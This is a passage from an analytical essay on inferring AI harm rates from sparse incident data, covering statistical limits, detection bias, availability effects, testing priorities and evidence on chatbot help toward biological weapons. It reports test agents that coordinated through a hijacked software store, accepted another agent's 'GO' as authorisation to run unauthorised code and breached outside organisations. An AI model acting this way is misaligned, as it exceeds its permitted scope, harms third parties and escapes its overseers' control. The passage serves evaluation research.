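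If a bank checked 10,000 payment calls and found no cloned voices, it could be 95% confident that the true share was below 3 in 10,000, provided its checks never missed one. If the checks caught only one cloned voice in ten, the limit would be 30 in 10,000. For cases that follow a Poisson process, the equivalent limit on the yearly rate is 3/(dT), where d is the fraction of cases detected and T is the number of years observed. Two years without a detected case are therefore consistent with up to 1.5 cases a year if every case is detected, and up to 15 a year if one in ten is.

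How much we can infer from an absence of reports therefore depends on who would have reported a harm. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report having had no burglary, the city probably has few or none, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much less reassuring. The lack of reports about most AI harms is closer to the 10% case.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators prefer this limit to raw reporting rates when they assign frequencies to some side effects, which can make side effects never seen in trials look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the overstatement grows when analysts combine several such limits. An AI evaluator who multiplied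 the upper limits for every step of an attack would overstate the probability of the whole attack in the same way.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice for AI harms, because evaluators with no documented case may still have laboratory demonstrations, test scores and evidence from similar crimes.

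### Rising capabilities

The Poisson model assumes a steady rate, but AI systems improve and more people use them. Suppose the rate of a harm doubles every six months. A month without a case two years ago then counts a sixteenth as much as a month without a case now. Two years without a case are equivalent to about eight months without one at today's rate, so the rule-of-three limit on today's rate rises from 1.5 to 4.4 cases a year, even if every case is detected.

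A longer record without cases would hardly lower the upper limit. However far back the record goes, it counts as at most about nine months of observation at today's rate, so the limit can't fall below roughly 4.2 cases a year. If the harm requires an ability that models gained only this spring, the years before then provide no evidence about the current rate.

Older observations also make an estimate change too slowly when a case occurs. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Rangel and Lévêque argue that ordinary Poisson and Bayesian methods fail because they wrongly assume that accidents are independent. Using a model that gives recent years more weight, they estimate that the 2011 Fukushima accident increased the risk of a core meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten.

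An evaluator can build this kind of forgetting into the Gamma prior. If she discards nine-tenths of her old evidence, Gamma(5, 10) becomes Gamma(0.5, 1). Her average estimate is still 0.5 cases a year, but a new case now makes her next estimate three times what it would be with no case, rather than a fifth higher. The faster reaction also brings more false alarms, because her estimate will jump even after a case that was just bad luck.

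### Detection after a first case

A first case also makes people look harder for others. Suppose a harm occurs 20 times a year and people document 5% of cases, or about one. Victims then learn from the publicity what to look for, and detection rises to 25%. The next year people document about five cases, although the harm is no more common. An analyst who still assumed 5% detection would infer a rate of about 100 a year.

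In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found breaches dating back to April. Cases found this way should be counted in the months when they occurred, which can flatten an apparent surge. Reporting delays can also make recent months seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the self-driving car incidents it studied.

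Detection can also fall when media attention fades. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that media interest in AI produces more reports, while incidents involving AI systems that have become routine may get less coverage. It says under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. If so, the count could later fall only because journalists have lost interest.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose estimating trends in harm and exposure separately, partly because constant biases distort a trend less than a total. A first case makes people want a trend estimate, but it also changes the biases, so the estimate is least reliable just after the case.

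Mengesha and colleagues give an example of how unstable such a count can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were broad accounts of many people's conversations, including one based on OpenAI's user statistics. Three others described safety tests.

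Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in databases as a hard lower bound on the true harm. That is reasonable if every entry is genuine, but the AI Incident Database also accepts allegations. For a harm with only one or two entries, a single false alarm could put the minimum above the true number. Their rule for abstaining is more useful here, as they recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). An evaluator who can't tell whether the detection rate is closer to 1% or 100% has a range spanning a factor of 100 before considering any other uncertainty.

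Researchers can sometimes directly measure what share of harms is detected. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and Abraham and colleagues used those reports to check a series of incidents drawn from the media. Without such a register, two teams could search independently for the same kind of harm. If one found 20 cases, the other found 10 and two appeared on both lists, the first team would have found a fifth of the second team's cases. That suggests its 20 cases are also about a fifth of all cases, for a total of about 100. The method needs some overlap, so it can't work when only one case is known.

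### Unusually large cases

Large losses are more likely to reach the news, which distorts estimates of a typical loss. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour that users reported on X, says its cases are likely to lean towards behaviour dramatic enough to post about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) raises the same concern about its 1,331 incidents involving children, because slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. It also notes that one product can generate many incidents, which violates the model's assumption that cases are independent.

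A made-up set of 100 voice-cloning frauds shows how large the distortion can be.

| Loss per fraud | Number of frauds | Chance that each becomes public | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| €100,000 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| €10 million | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The frauds cost €11.8 million in total, an average of €118,000 each. About three become public, with an average loss of around €3.6 million, roughly 30 times the average for all the frauds. Hong Kong's three recorded losses were similarly uneven, and Arup's made up most of the total.

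Correcting for the number of missing cases but not their size makes the estimate of total losses less accurate. An analyst who knew that 2.8% of frauds become public would correctly infer that there had been about 100. But multiplying 100 by the average public loss would give her a total of about €361 million, when the real figure is €11.8 million. To avoid this error, she would need a separate detection probability for each size of loss, or a source that also includes small frauds, such as an insurer's claims.

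## Why one case draws so much attention

Large losses are more likely to reach the news and are easier to remember. A famous case can therefore change what individuals believe about a risk. It can also change what governments and companies do about that risk, which doesn't always follow from what individuals believe.

### Judging frequency by memory

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they played recordings of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some listeners then recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

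Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. Anyone trying to recall deepfake frauds in Hong Kong will probably think of the Arup case before the HK$4 million case four months later.

Trying harder may not reduce the bias much. In another of the experiments, 105 of 152 people wrongly thought that most of five letters, including K and R, appeared more often as the first letter of English words than as the third. Tversky and Kahneman found the same bias when they paid people for accuracy.

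Each of these experiments had a correct answer that could be found by counting. None measured how much one vivid incident changes a person's estimate of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman discuss that question at the end of the paper, but they offer everyday examples instead of data. For instance, a driver who passes an overturned car may feel for a while that accidents are more likely.

In 1978, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. According to *Availability*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, but suicide was twice as common. A plausible explanation is that people talk more about murders, but the errors alone don't show that this is the cause.

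Fear can also make people disregard a probability altogether, which Sunstein (2002) treats as a separate problem in *Probability Neglect*. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water in vivid terms and asked people what they would pay to eliminate it. The amounts did not vary even when the risk was ten times as large. If the public reacts to AI incidents in this way, people may demand the same precautions even after an evaluator corrects an estimate from 10% to 1%.

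A small accident can deserve a lot of attention if it reveals something about a poorly understood system. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this an accident's signal value in *Perception of Risk* (1987). A train crash may kill many people and cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet it alarmed people far away because they took it as a warning of something worse. Slovic drew on ratings of 81 hazards, which differed mainly in how much dread they inspired and how unfamiliar they seemed. Accidents with dreaded, unfamiliar technologies had the highest signal value.

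Signal value resembles the likelihood ratio, since a surprising accident should change beliefs more than an expected one. But Slovic studied how people perceive hazards, and people can misread an accident as easily as they miscount names.

### How institutions respond

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem up the public and political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Public anger over the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on oil spill clean-ups. The Three Mile Island accident frightened many people but led to little legislation, which Birkland attributes to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarised political debate.

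*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how concern can grow after an event even if nobody learns anything new about the risk. People who know little about the risk adopt what others seem to believe (an informational cascade), and some people express beliefs they don't hold, or keep quiet about their doubts, to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). As more people talk about the risk, examples become easier to recall and the risk seems more likely, so still more people talk about it.

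Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider them threatening. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising petitions and protests, and that August the state agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

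The EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity began. As with the Exxon Valdez, the event gave political force to an existing proposal.

Kuran and Sunstein call Gibbs an availability entrepreneur, someone who tries to start a cascade to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. They conclude that nobody had proved the waste ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and cite several official studies that found no abnormal health trends. But studies of fewer than a thousand relocated families could easily miss a moderate increase in a rare disease, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

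Kuran and Sunstein also use a memorable story to argue that memorable stories mislead people, and they "plead guilty" to this in a footnote. Their cases show that a cascade can produce expensive policies on weak evidence, but not how often this happens, because they chose the cases to illustrate it. They accept that campaigns that set off cascades often do good by overcoming "public torpor" about neglected problems.

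Reports of AI incidents are prone to informational cascades because few people can check them. A reader who sees Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 in a dozen articles may become much more confident in it, even though most of the articles only repeat it.

### Risks that people ignore

There is also good evidence that people pay too little attention to rare events they haven't experienced. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked students to choose between gambles. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. When students read a description of the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Among those who had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes on a computer, only 28% did.

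One reason is that the students drew small samples. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. The students also gave more weight to their most recent draws, so a person who learns this way could neglect a rare loss until it happens and then overreact to it.

People often find near misses reassuring, even though they should help to correct this neglect. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people judged the manager of a space mission much more favourably when the mission had escaped disaster by luck than when it had failed, although the manager had made the same decisions. In a related experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm.

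Even people who have experienced a disaster may prepare only for another one like it. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that flood plain managers were "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought they should worry about.

OpenAI's staff may have discounted a near miss in June 2026, when they let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert. The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it could have at the time. Still, the staff would have seen many test runs end without serious consequences, and such experience leads people to underestimate the risk of a rare loss.

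These findings are compatible with the availability heuristic. Someone who reads a vivid description of an attack may overestimate the risk, while an engineer who has run thousands of tests without an attack may be reassured and underestimate it. A vivid case may bring the engineer's estimate closer to the truth.

An experiment could help distinguish such a correction from an overreaction. Researchers could give some evaluators a dramatic account of an attack and others the same facts in a plain table, then ask both groups for the probability of a similar attack within a year. Suppose the first group's average answer is 55% and the second group's is 10%, so that vividness added 45 percentage points. The dramatic account caused an overreaction if a careful estimate from other evidence is 5%, but if that estimate is 40%, the first group is much closer to it than the second.

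Without an experiment, one can look at how people respond to later evidence. People who are correcting earlier neglect should worry less when a case turns out to be a false alarm, as PromptLock did, and should start to look at related dangers that have not yet caused an incident. If people worry only about a repeat of the same event, availability is a more likely explanation.

### The reaction to the Hugging Face attack

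Signal value, meaning what an event suggests about future risks, explains the reaction to the Hugging Face attack better than the known harm does. Nobody was hurt in the attack, whereas the Arup fraud cost HK$200 million and had little visible effect on banking rules. Banks and police understood impersonation fraud long before Arup, but few people outside AI safety research had expected hundreds of test agents to cooperate in a break-in.

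The Next Web reported that by mid-August 2026, House Democrats had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand answers about rogue agents, and Britain's regulator had said it was monitoring the problem. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law or rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. He fits Kuran and Sunstein's description of an availability entrepreneur, though he also had an obvious reason to want disclosure, since the agents had attacked his company.

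House Democrats were probably not responding to the Hugging Face attack alone, since they also sent their letter to Anthropic, which had found three more breaches when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. The attack therefore seems to have drawn attention partly by prompting the discovery of other cases. Kuran and Sunstein's theory doesn't require this kind of feedback, in which the later cases were new evidence and not just repetition.

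People can also be too quick to connect other news to a famous case. When The Next Web covered the reported break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team, which the company disputes, its main point was that the break-up came a few weeks after the attack, though it acknowledged that the timing didn't prove a connection. It published before asking OpenAI for comment and later wrote that it should have asked. Readers who saw only the original version could easily have taken a contested staffing report as further evidence of the danger the attack had revealed.

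Attention to the attack lasted at least four months inside OpenAI, which was still drawing lessons from it on 18 November. It is much harder to tell whether the public stayed interested, because nobody appears to have published a count of coverage over time. A useful count would give the share of AI news that mentioned the attack each month, since the total amount of AI news also changes.

Official letters and promises to monitor a problem take little effort, so they are weak evidence of lasting political attention. After Love Canal, by contrast, Congress passed a law within about two years of the first national publicity, and in 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. If Birkland is right about Three Mile Island, the Hugging Face attack may be less likely to have such an effect, because most of the damage was invisible to the public. But OpenAI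 itself proposed shared standards for developers on 30 November, so legislators have a written proposal they could take up.

### What evaluators give up

Evaluators who spend more days on the last incident have fewer for other work. Suppose a team has 100 days to test five risk domains, and every 20 days of testing in a domain finds half of the serious problems that remain there. Four of the domains have four serious problems each. The fifth, agents escaping from tests, has just had an incident, and the team doesn't know whether it has four serious problems or eight.

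| How the team spends 100 days | Problems found if the fifth domain has 4 | Problems found if it has 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days on each domain | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 36 days on agent escapes, 16 on each other domain | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 60 days on agent escapes, 10 on each other domain | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 20 days on agent escapes, 40 on repeating the known attack, 10 on each other domain | 6.7 | 8.7 |

If agent escapes do have twice as many problems, as the incident suggested, a moderate shift works best. Even then, a large shift uncovers fewer problems than no shift, because the first days spent on each neglected domain uncover more problems than the last days spent on the popular one. The final row assumes that the developer has already fixed the known attack, so repeating it for 40 days uncovers nothing. Repeating the attack would be of some use in checking the fix, but that shouldn't take 40 days.

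Evaluators can reply that a real incident makes their tests better as well as more popular. Few of them would have invented a test in which agents turn a software store into a message board, or accept another agent's "GO" as permission to run unauthorised code. If these details doubled the speed of testing for agent escapes, in 20 days the team would find six of the eight problems instead of four. Its total would rise from 12 to 14, and it would not have to take any time from other domains.

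Copying the details too closely would waste some of this benefit. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who have constructed one compelling scenario find it harder to think of others. A team that tests only for agents coordinating through message boards could miss agents that coordinate through shared files, or one agent that escapes alone. The team could instead use the July attack to write tests that vary the communication channel, the number of agents and the kind of task. It could also keep a few variations hidden from the people who build the safeguards.

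## Whether a risk needs an incident before it is worth testing for

Evaluators can build new tests from the details of the Hugging Face attack, but for many other risks they have no incident to learn from. A sceptic might object to testing for those risks at all:

1. Testing effort should follow evidence of harm.
2. A risk that has never caused an incident has no such evidence behind it.
3. Testing for that risk is therefore speculation, and evaluators should spend the effort on something else.

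The argument for waiting for an incident assumes that testing should follow evidence of harm and that a risk with no incident lacks such evidence. No single meaning of "evidence of harm" makes both premises true. If it means evidence that a harm has already happened, the second premise is true, but it is hard to see why testing should wait. Engineers, for example, park heavy lorries on a new bridge before they open it. If it means evidence that a harm could happen, the first premise is reasonable, but the second is false, because laboratory work or similar crimes committed without AI can supply that evidence before any incident.

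### When it makes sense to wait

Even if only real harm counted as evidence, some of it might have gone undetected. People could easily miss a covert campaign to influence an election. They would almost certainly notice an attack that killed thousands, though they might not learn for years whether the attacker had used a chatbot. A lack of known incidents is therefore weaker evidence against the risk of influence campaigns than against the risk of mass killings.

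The problem with waiting for an incident before testing for mass killings is how much harm the first one would do. Suppose tests for a risk cost $10 million a year and prevent a fifth of the harm. For frauds as large as Arup's, about $25 million each, the tests pay for themselves only if there would otherwise be at least two a year. Somebody would probably notice frauds that frequent soon, so evaluators lose little by waiting for a case. For an attack that costs $100 billion, the tests pay for themselves even if one would otherwise happen only once in 2,000 years. Nobody can learn a rate that low by waiting, and the first attack would cost as much as 10,000 years of tests.

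The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Researchers have robust empirical evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for some other risks.

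Testing partly resolves the dilemma, because it is much less burdensome than a ban and produces some of the missing evidence. It can't fully resolve it because the tests are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often detect when they are being tested, and that pre-release results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

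### Unlimited imagined risks and interested testers

The sceptic can reply that the calculation above would justify testing for everything, because anyone can imagine a larger disaster. If the loss is $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, the same tests pay for themselves even if the disaster happens only once in two million years, and nobody can show that a risk is smaller than that. The calculation therefore doesn't help evaluators choose which risks to test for.

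The people who run the tests may also have an interest in the results. Evaluators need funding, and a developer may like to hear that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Outsiders often can't check the findings. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, said the chatbot had described how to release a modified pathogen in a public transit system, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He withheld the pathogen's name for fear of inspiring an attack, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from identifying the chatbot. Both are good reasons for secrecy, but they leave the public with less evidence than it had about GTG-1002.

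Testing can cause harm too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations in similar tests. A sceptic could fairly say that these evaluations caused the kind of harm they were meant to help prevent.

These objections justify being selective about tests, but not waiting for an incident. An evaluator can require a specific account of how the harm would happen and a test that could show the worry is exaggerated. Many imagined disasters fail one of these requirements. Waiting for an incident wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because interested parties write incident reports too. The danger from the tests themselves is a reason to isolate them properly, and perhaps to skip some of the riskiest ones.

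OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dealt with imagined risks through a separate workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", while most testing concentrated on a short list of categories. That division seems sensible, since thinking about a strange risk takes little work and building a good test for it takes much more.

### What OpenAI's criteria require

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. None of the criteria requires an incident, though an incident could help a risk meet some of them.

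| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What a first incident could add |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Proof that at least part of the path works |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Ideas for tests |
| Severe | A plausible way to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Little, unless the incident was enormous |
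| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021 | A good deal, if investigators can show what AI contributed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Some evidence of how fast the harm unfolds |

OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

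The most debatable requirement is that a risk be measurable. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower category, which it researches without setting formal thresholds. It expects nuclear risks to be among the most severe, but it can't fully study weapons development without access to classified information. A company that follows this rule will concentrate on the risks it can test, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

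### The 2024 robocall and the treatment of persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework despite a famous incident. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The evidence that AI was used is unusually good, because the political consultant Steve Kramer admitted commissioning the call and a magician said he had made the recording. The evidence of harm is much weaker, since nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of the call.

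Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law. Robocalls that use them therefore generally need the recipient's consent. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before the incident, so the call probably sped up a decision already under consideration.

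OpenAI listed persuasion among its tracked risks in December 2023, a month before the robocall. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying the category didn't fit its criteria, including its definition of severe harm. OpenAI therefore didn't need an incident to start tracking the risk, and the robocall wasn't enough to make it continue. The mental health tests OpenAI added after the Raine lawsuit suggest that incidents can still influence what it tests.

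The robocall also provided almost no evidence about whether a language model could change people's minds through its arguments, which is the ability OpenAI had been testing. A person decided what the call would say, and the software supplied only the voice. The case did show that someone could cheaply impersonate a president.

Critics still thought the removal was a mistake. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, who considered the change unwise because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. Persuasion is also less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. For instance, chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a test that measured only how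 often they changed people's minds would count that as a danger.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. That document uses a much lower bar for severe harm, set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The new category covers influence operations and election interference but has no detailed risk levels, whereas cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control have three each. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

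For manipulation, OpenAI relies mainly on finding misuse after it starts, which is close to the sceptic's approach. This is easier to defend for manipulation than for biological weapons, since one propaganda campaign is unlikely to kill thousands of people. But monitoring works only if the campaign uses OpenAI's models and OpenAI can recognise it.

Manipulation probably returned mainly because of European law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks. An earlier draft had made testing for disinformation optional, which worried some members of the European Parliament,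 according to Goldman and Kahn.

The code requires developers to assess all four listed risks even if they have no incidents to report, and it generally asks for state-of-the-art model evaluations of each. OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release doesn't fit well with that. Under separate rules, developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harms within fifteen. These reports can improve later tests.

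### Biological weapons: the search for a first case

Developers have tested for biological risks for years without a documented attack. As of late 2026, there still appears to be no clear public case of a biological attack in which AI helped the attacker, though some cases come closer than anything known in 2025.

One is a plot in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says police there arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of plotting for the Islamic State and trying to extract ricin, a poison, from castor beans. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an automated entry, mentions someone police arrested for planning an attack after consulting AI, presumably the same man. The entry calls this "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm". However, no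 attack took place, and a physician might have got as far using library books. The case offers some evidence that would-be attackers consult chatbots but very little that chatbots help them.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several scientists whose work with Claude could have helped develop biological weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies. In one, from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful by repeatedly infecting live animals with it. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic could tell that the work was for a military research institute, but not whether anyone meant to use it as a weapon. Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines.

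Others described the cases with more certainty than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that the researchers used the models to develop such weapons. If Anthropic couldn't determine the purpose from the users' own conversations, its report can't support either description. Anthropic says none of the biological cases involved its most capable models.

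A Wall Street Journal investigation in July had found that hundreds of people made more explicit requests, asking ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Experts who reviewed the conversations thought some answers were accurate and simple enough for someone with high school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to US police, and no US law required it to, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

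Even a thousand such users would be about one in 800,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Many were probably curious or testing the filters. But one capable attacker would be enough to cause harm. If companies don't report suspicious users, the public may not hear about attempts that fail.

### What stands in for an incident

Without an AI-enabled attack to study, evaluators use earlier attacks to judge where AI might help. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites an Indian assessment that recorded more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, mainly because the perpetrators' ricin was crude and very impure. TechRound describes a report from the research organisation RAND, which says the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed because its members didn't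 understand the bacterium well enough.

By the rule of three, 40 attempts without mass casualties would put the risk per attempt below about 7.5%. That limit applies to attackers like the earlier ones. If most of them failed for lack of knowledge, and a chatbot could supply it, their failures would be weak evidence about attackers who have one. If they failed because the practical work is difficult, their record is more reassuring. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist quoted by Ynetnews, favours the second explanation. He compares the work to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, which he doubts an amateur could do. He and others worry more about what AI could do for people who already have technical expertise.

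Demonstrations by experts can also substitute for an incident. Relman told The New York Times that the chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, describes how the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande filled a container with a dozen easily available ingredients that Claude had recommended for starting a pandemic. Hiebert concludes that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. But the demonstration supports only the claim that someone can obtain the ingredients, because Casagrande didn't make a weapon. An expert may also spot chatbot mistakes that a novice would follow.

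AI companies made a similar point in reply to the testers. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes Alex Sanderford of Anthropic as saying there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

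The same companies had already tightened their safeguards in case their models could enable it. Anthropic calls the extra protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 a "precautionary decision". In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability, which means it might give novices meaningful help to create a known threat, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could. OpenAI has since said that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

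A High rating on these grounds is a decision about which mistake to risk, not a measurement of danger. Anthropic told Volz that evaluations in 2025 had found its older models unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that its current models are more capable. If those older models include Claude Opus 4, a sceptic could call the 2025 protections a false alarm, though Anthropic could answer that it had them working before it needed them.

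### The Hong trial

The best evidence on whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory is the experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

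The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that chatbots helped novices finish the whole sequence.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

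Suppose a reader initially gave a 50% chance that chatbots double a novice's odds and a 50% chance that they make no difference. A trial like this would find no significant difference 64% of the time if chatbots double the odds, and about 95% of the time if they make no difference. The likelihood ratio is 0.67, so the reader's probability of a doubling should fall from 50% to 40%. If the reader had considered a tripling instead, its probability should fall from 50% to 22%. Using the actual counts would make both falls somewhat larger, because the group with chatbots did slightly worse.

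Other results in the trial are more favourable to the chatbots. Of the participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days earlier. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses more of the data. The chatbots most likely gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely.

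The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. These findings are evidence against assuming that a high score on a written biology test means an amateur could do the work. They also complicate RAND's 2025 claim, which Futurism cites, that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding laypeople, because even detailed guidance may leave most novices unable to finish.

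The trial can't show what trained scientists could do with a chatbot, or what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials secretly, so in that respect their work was easier than a real plot would be. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A null result suits AI developers, who have told reporters that their chatbots don't enable attacks. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These precautions make it hard to bias the result in either direction.

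A sceptic who cites the trial as a reason to worry less about biological weapons relies on the kind of test that the original argument would rule out.

### The Reactor Safety Study

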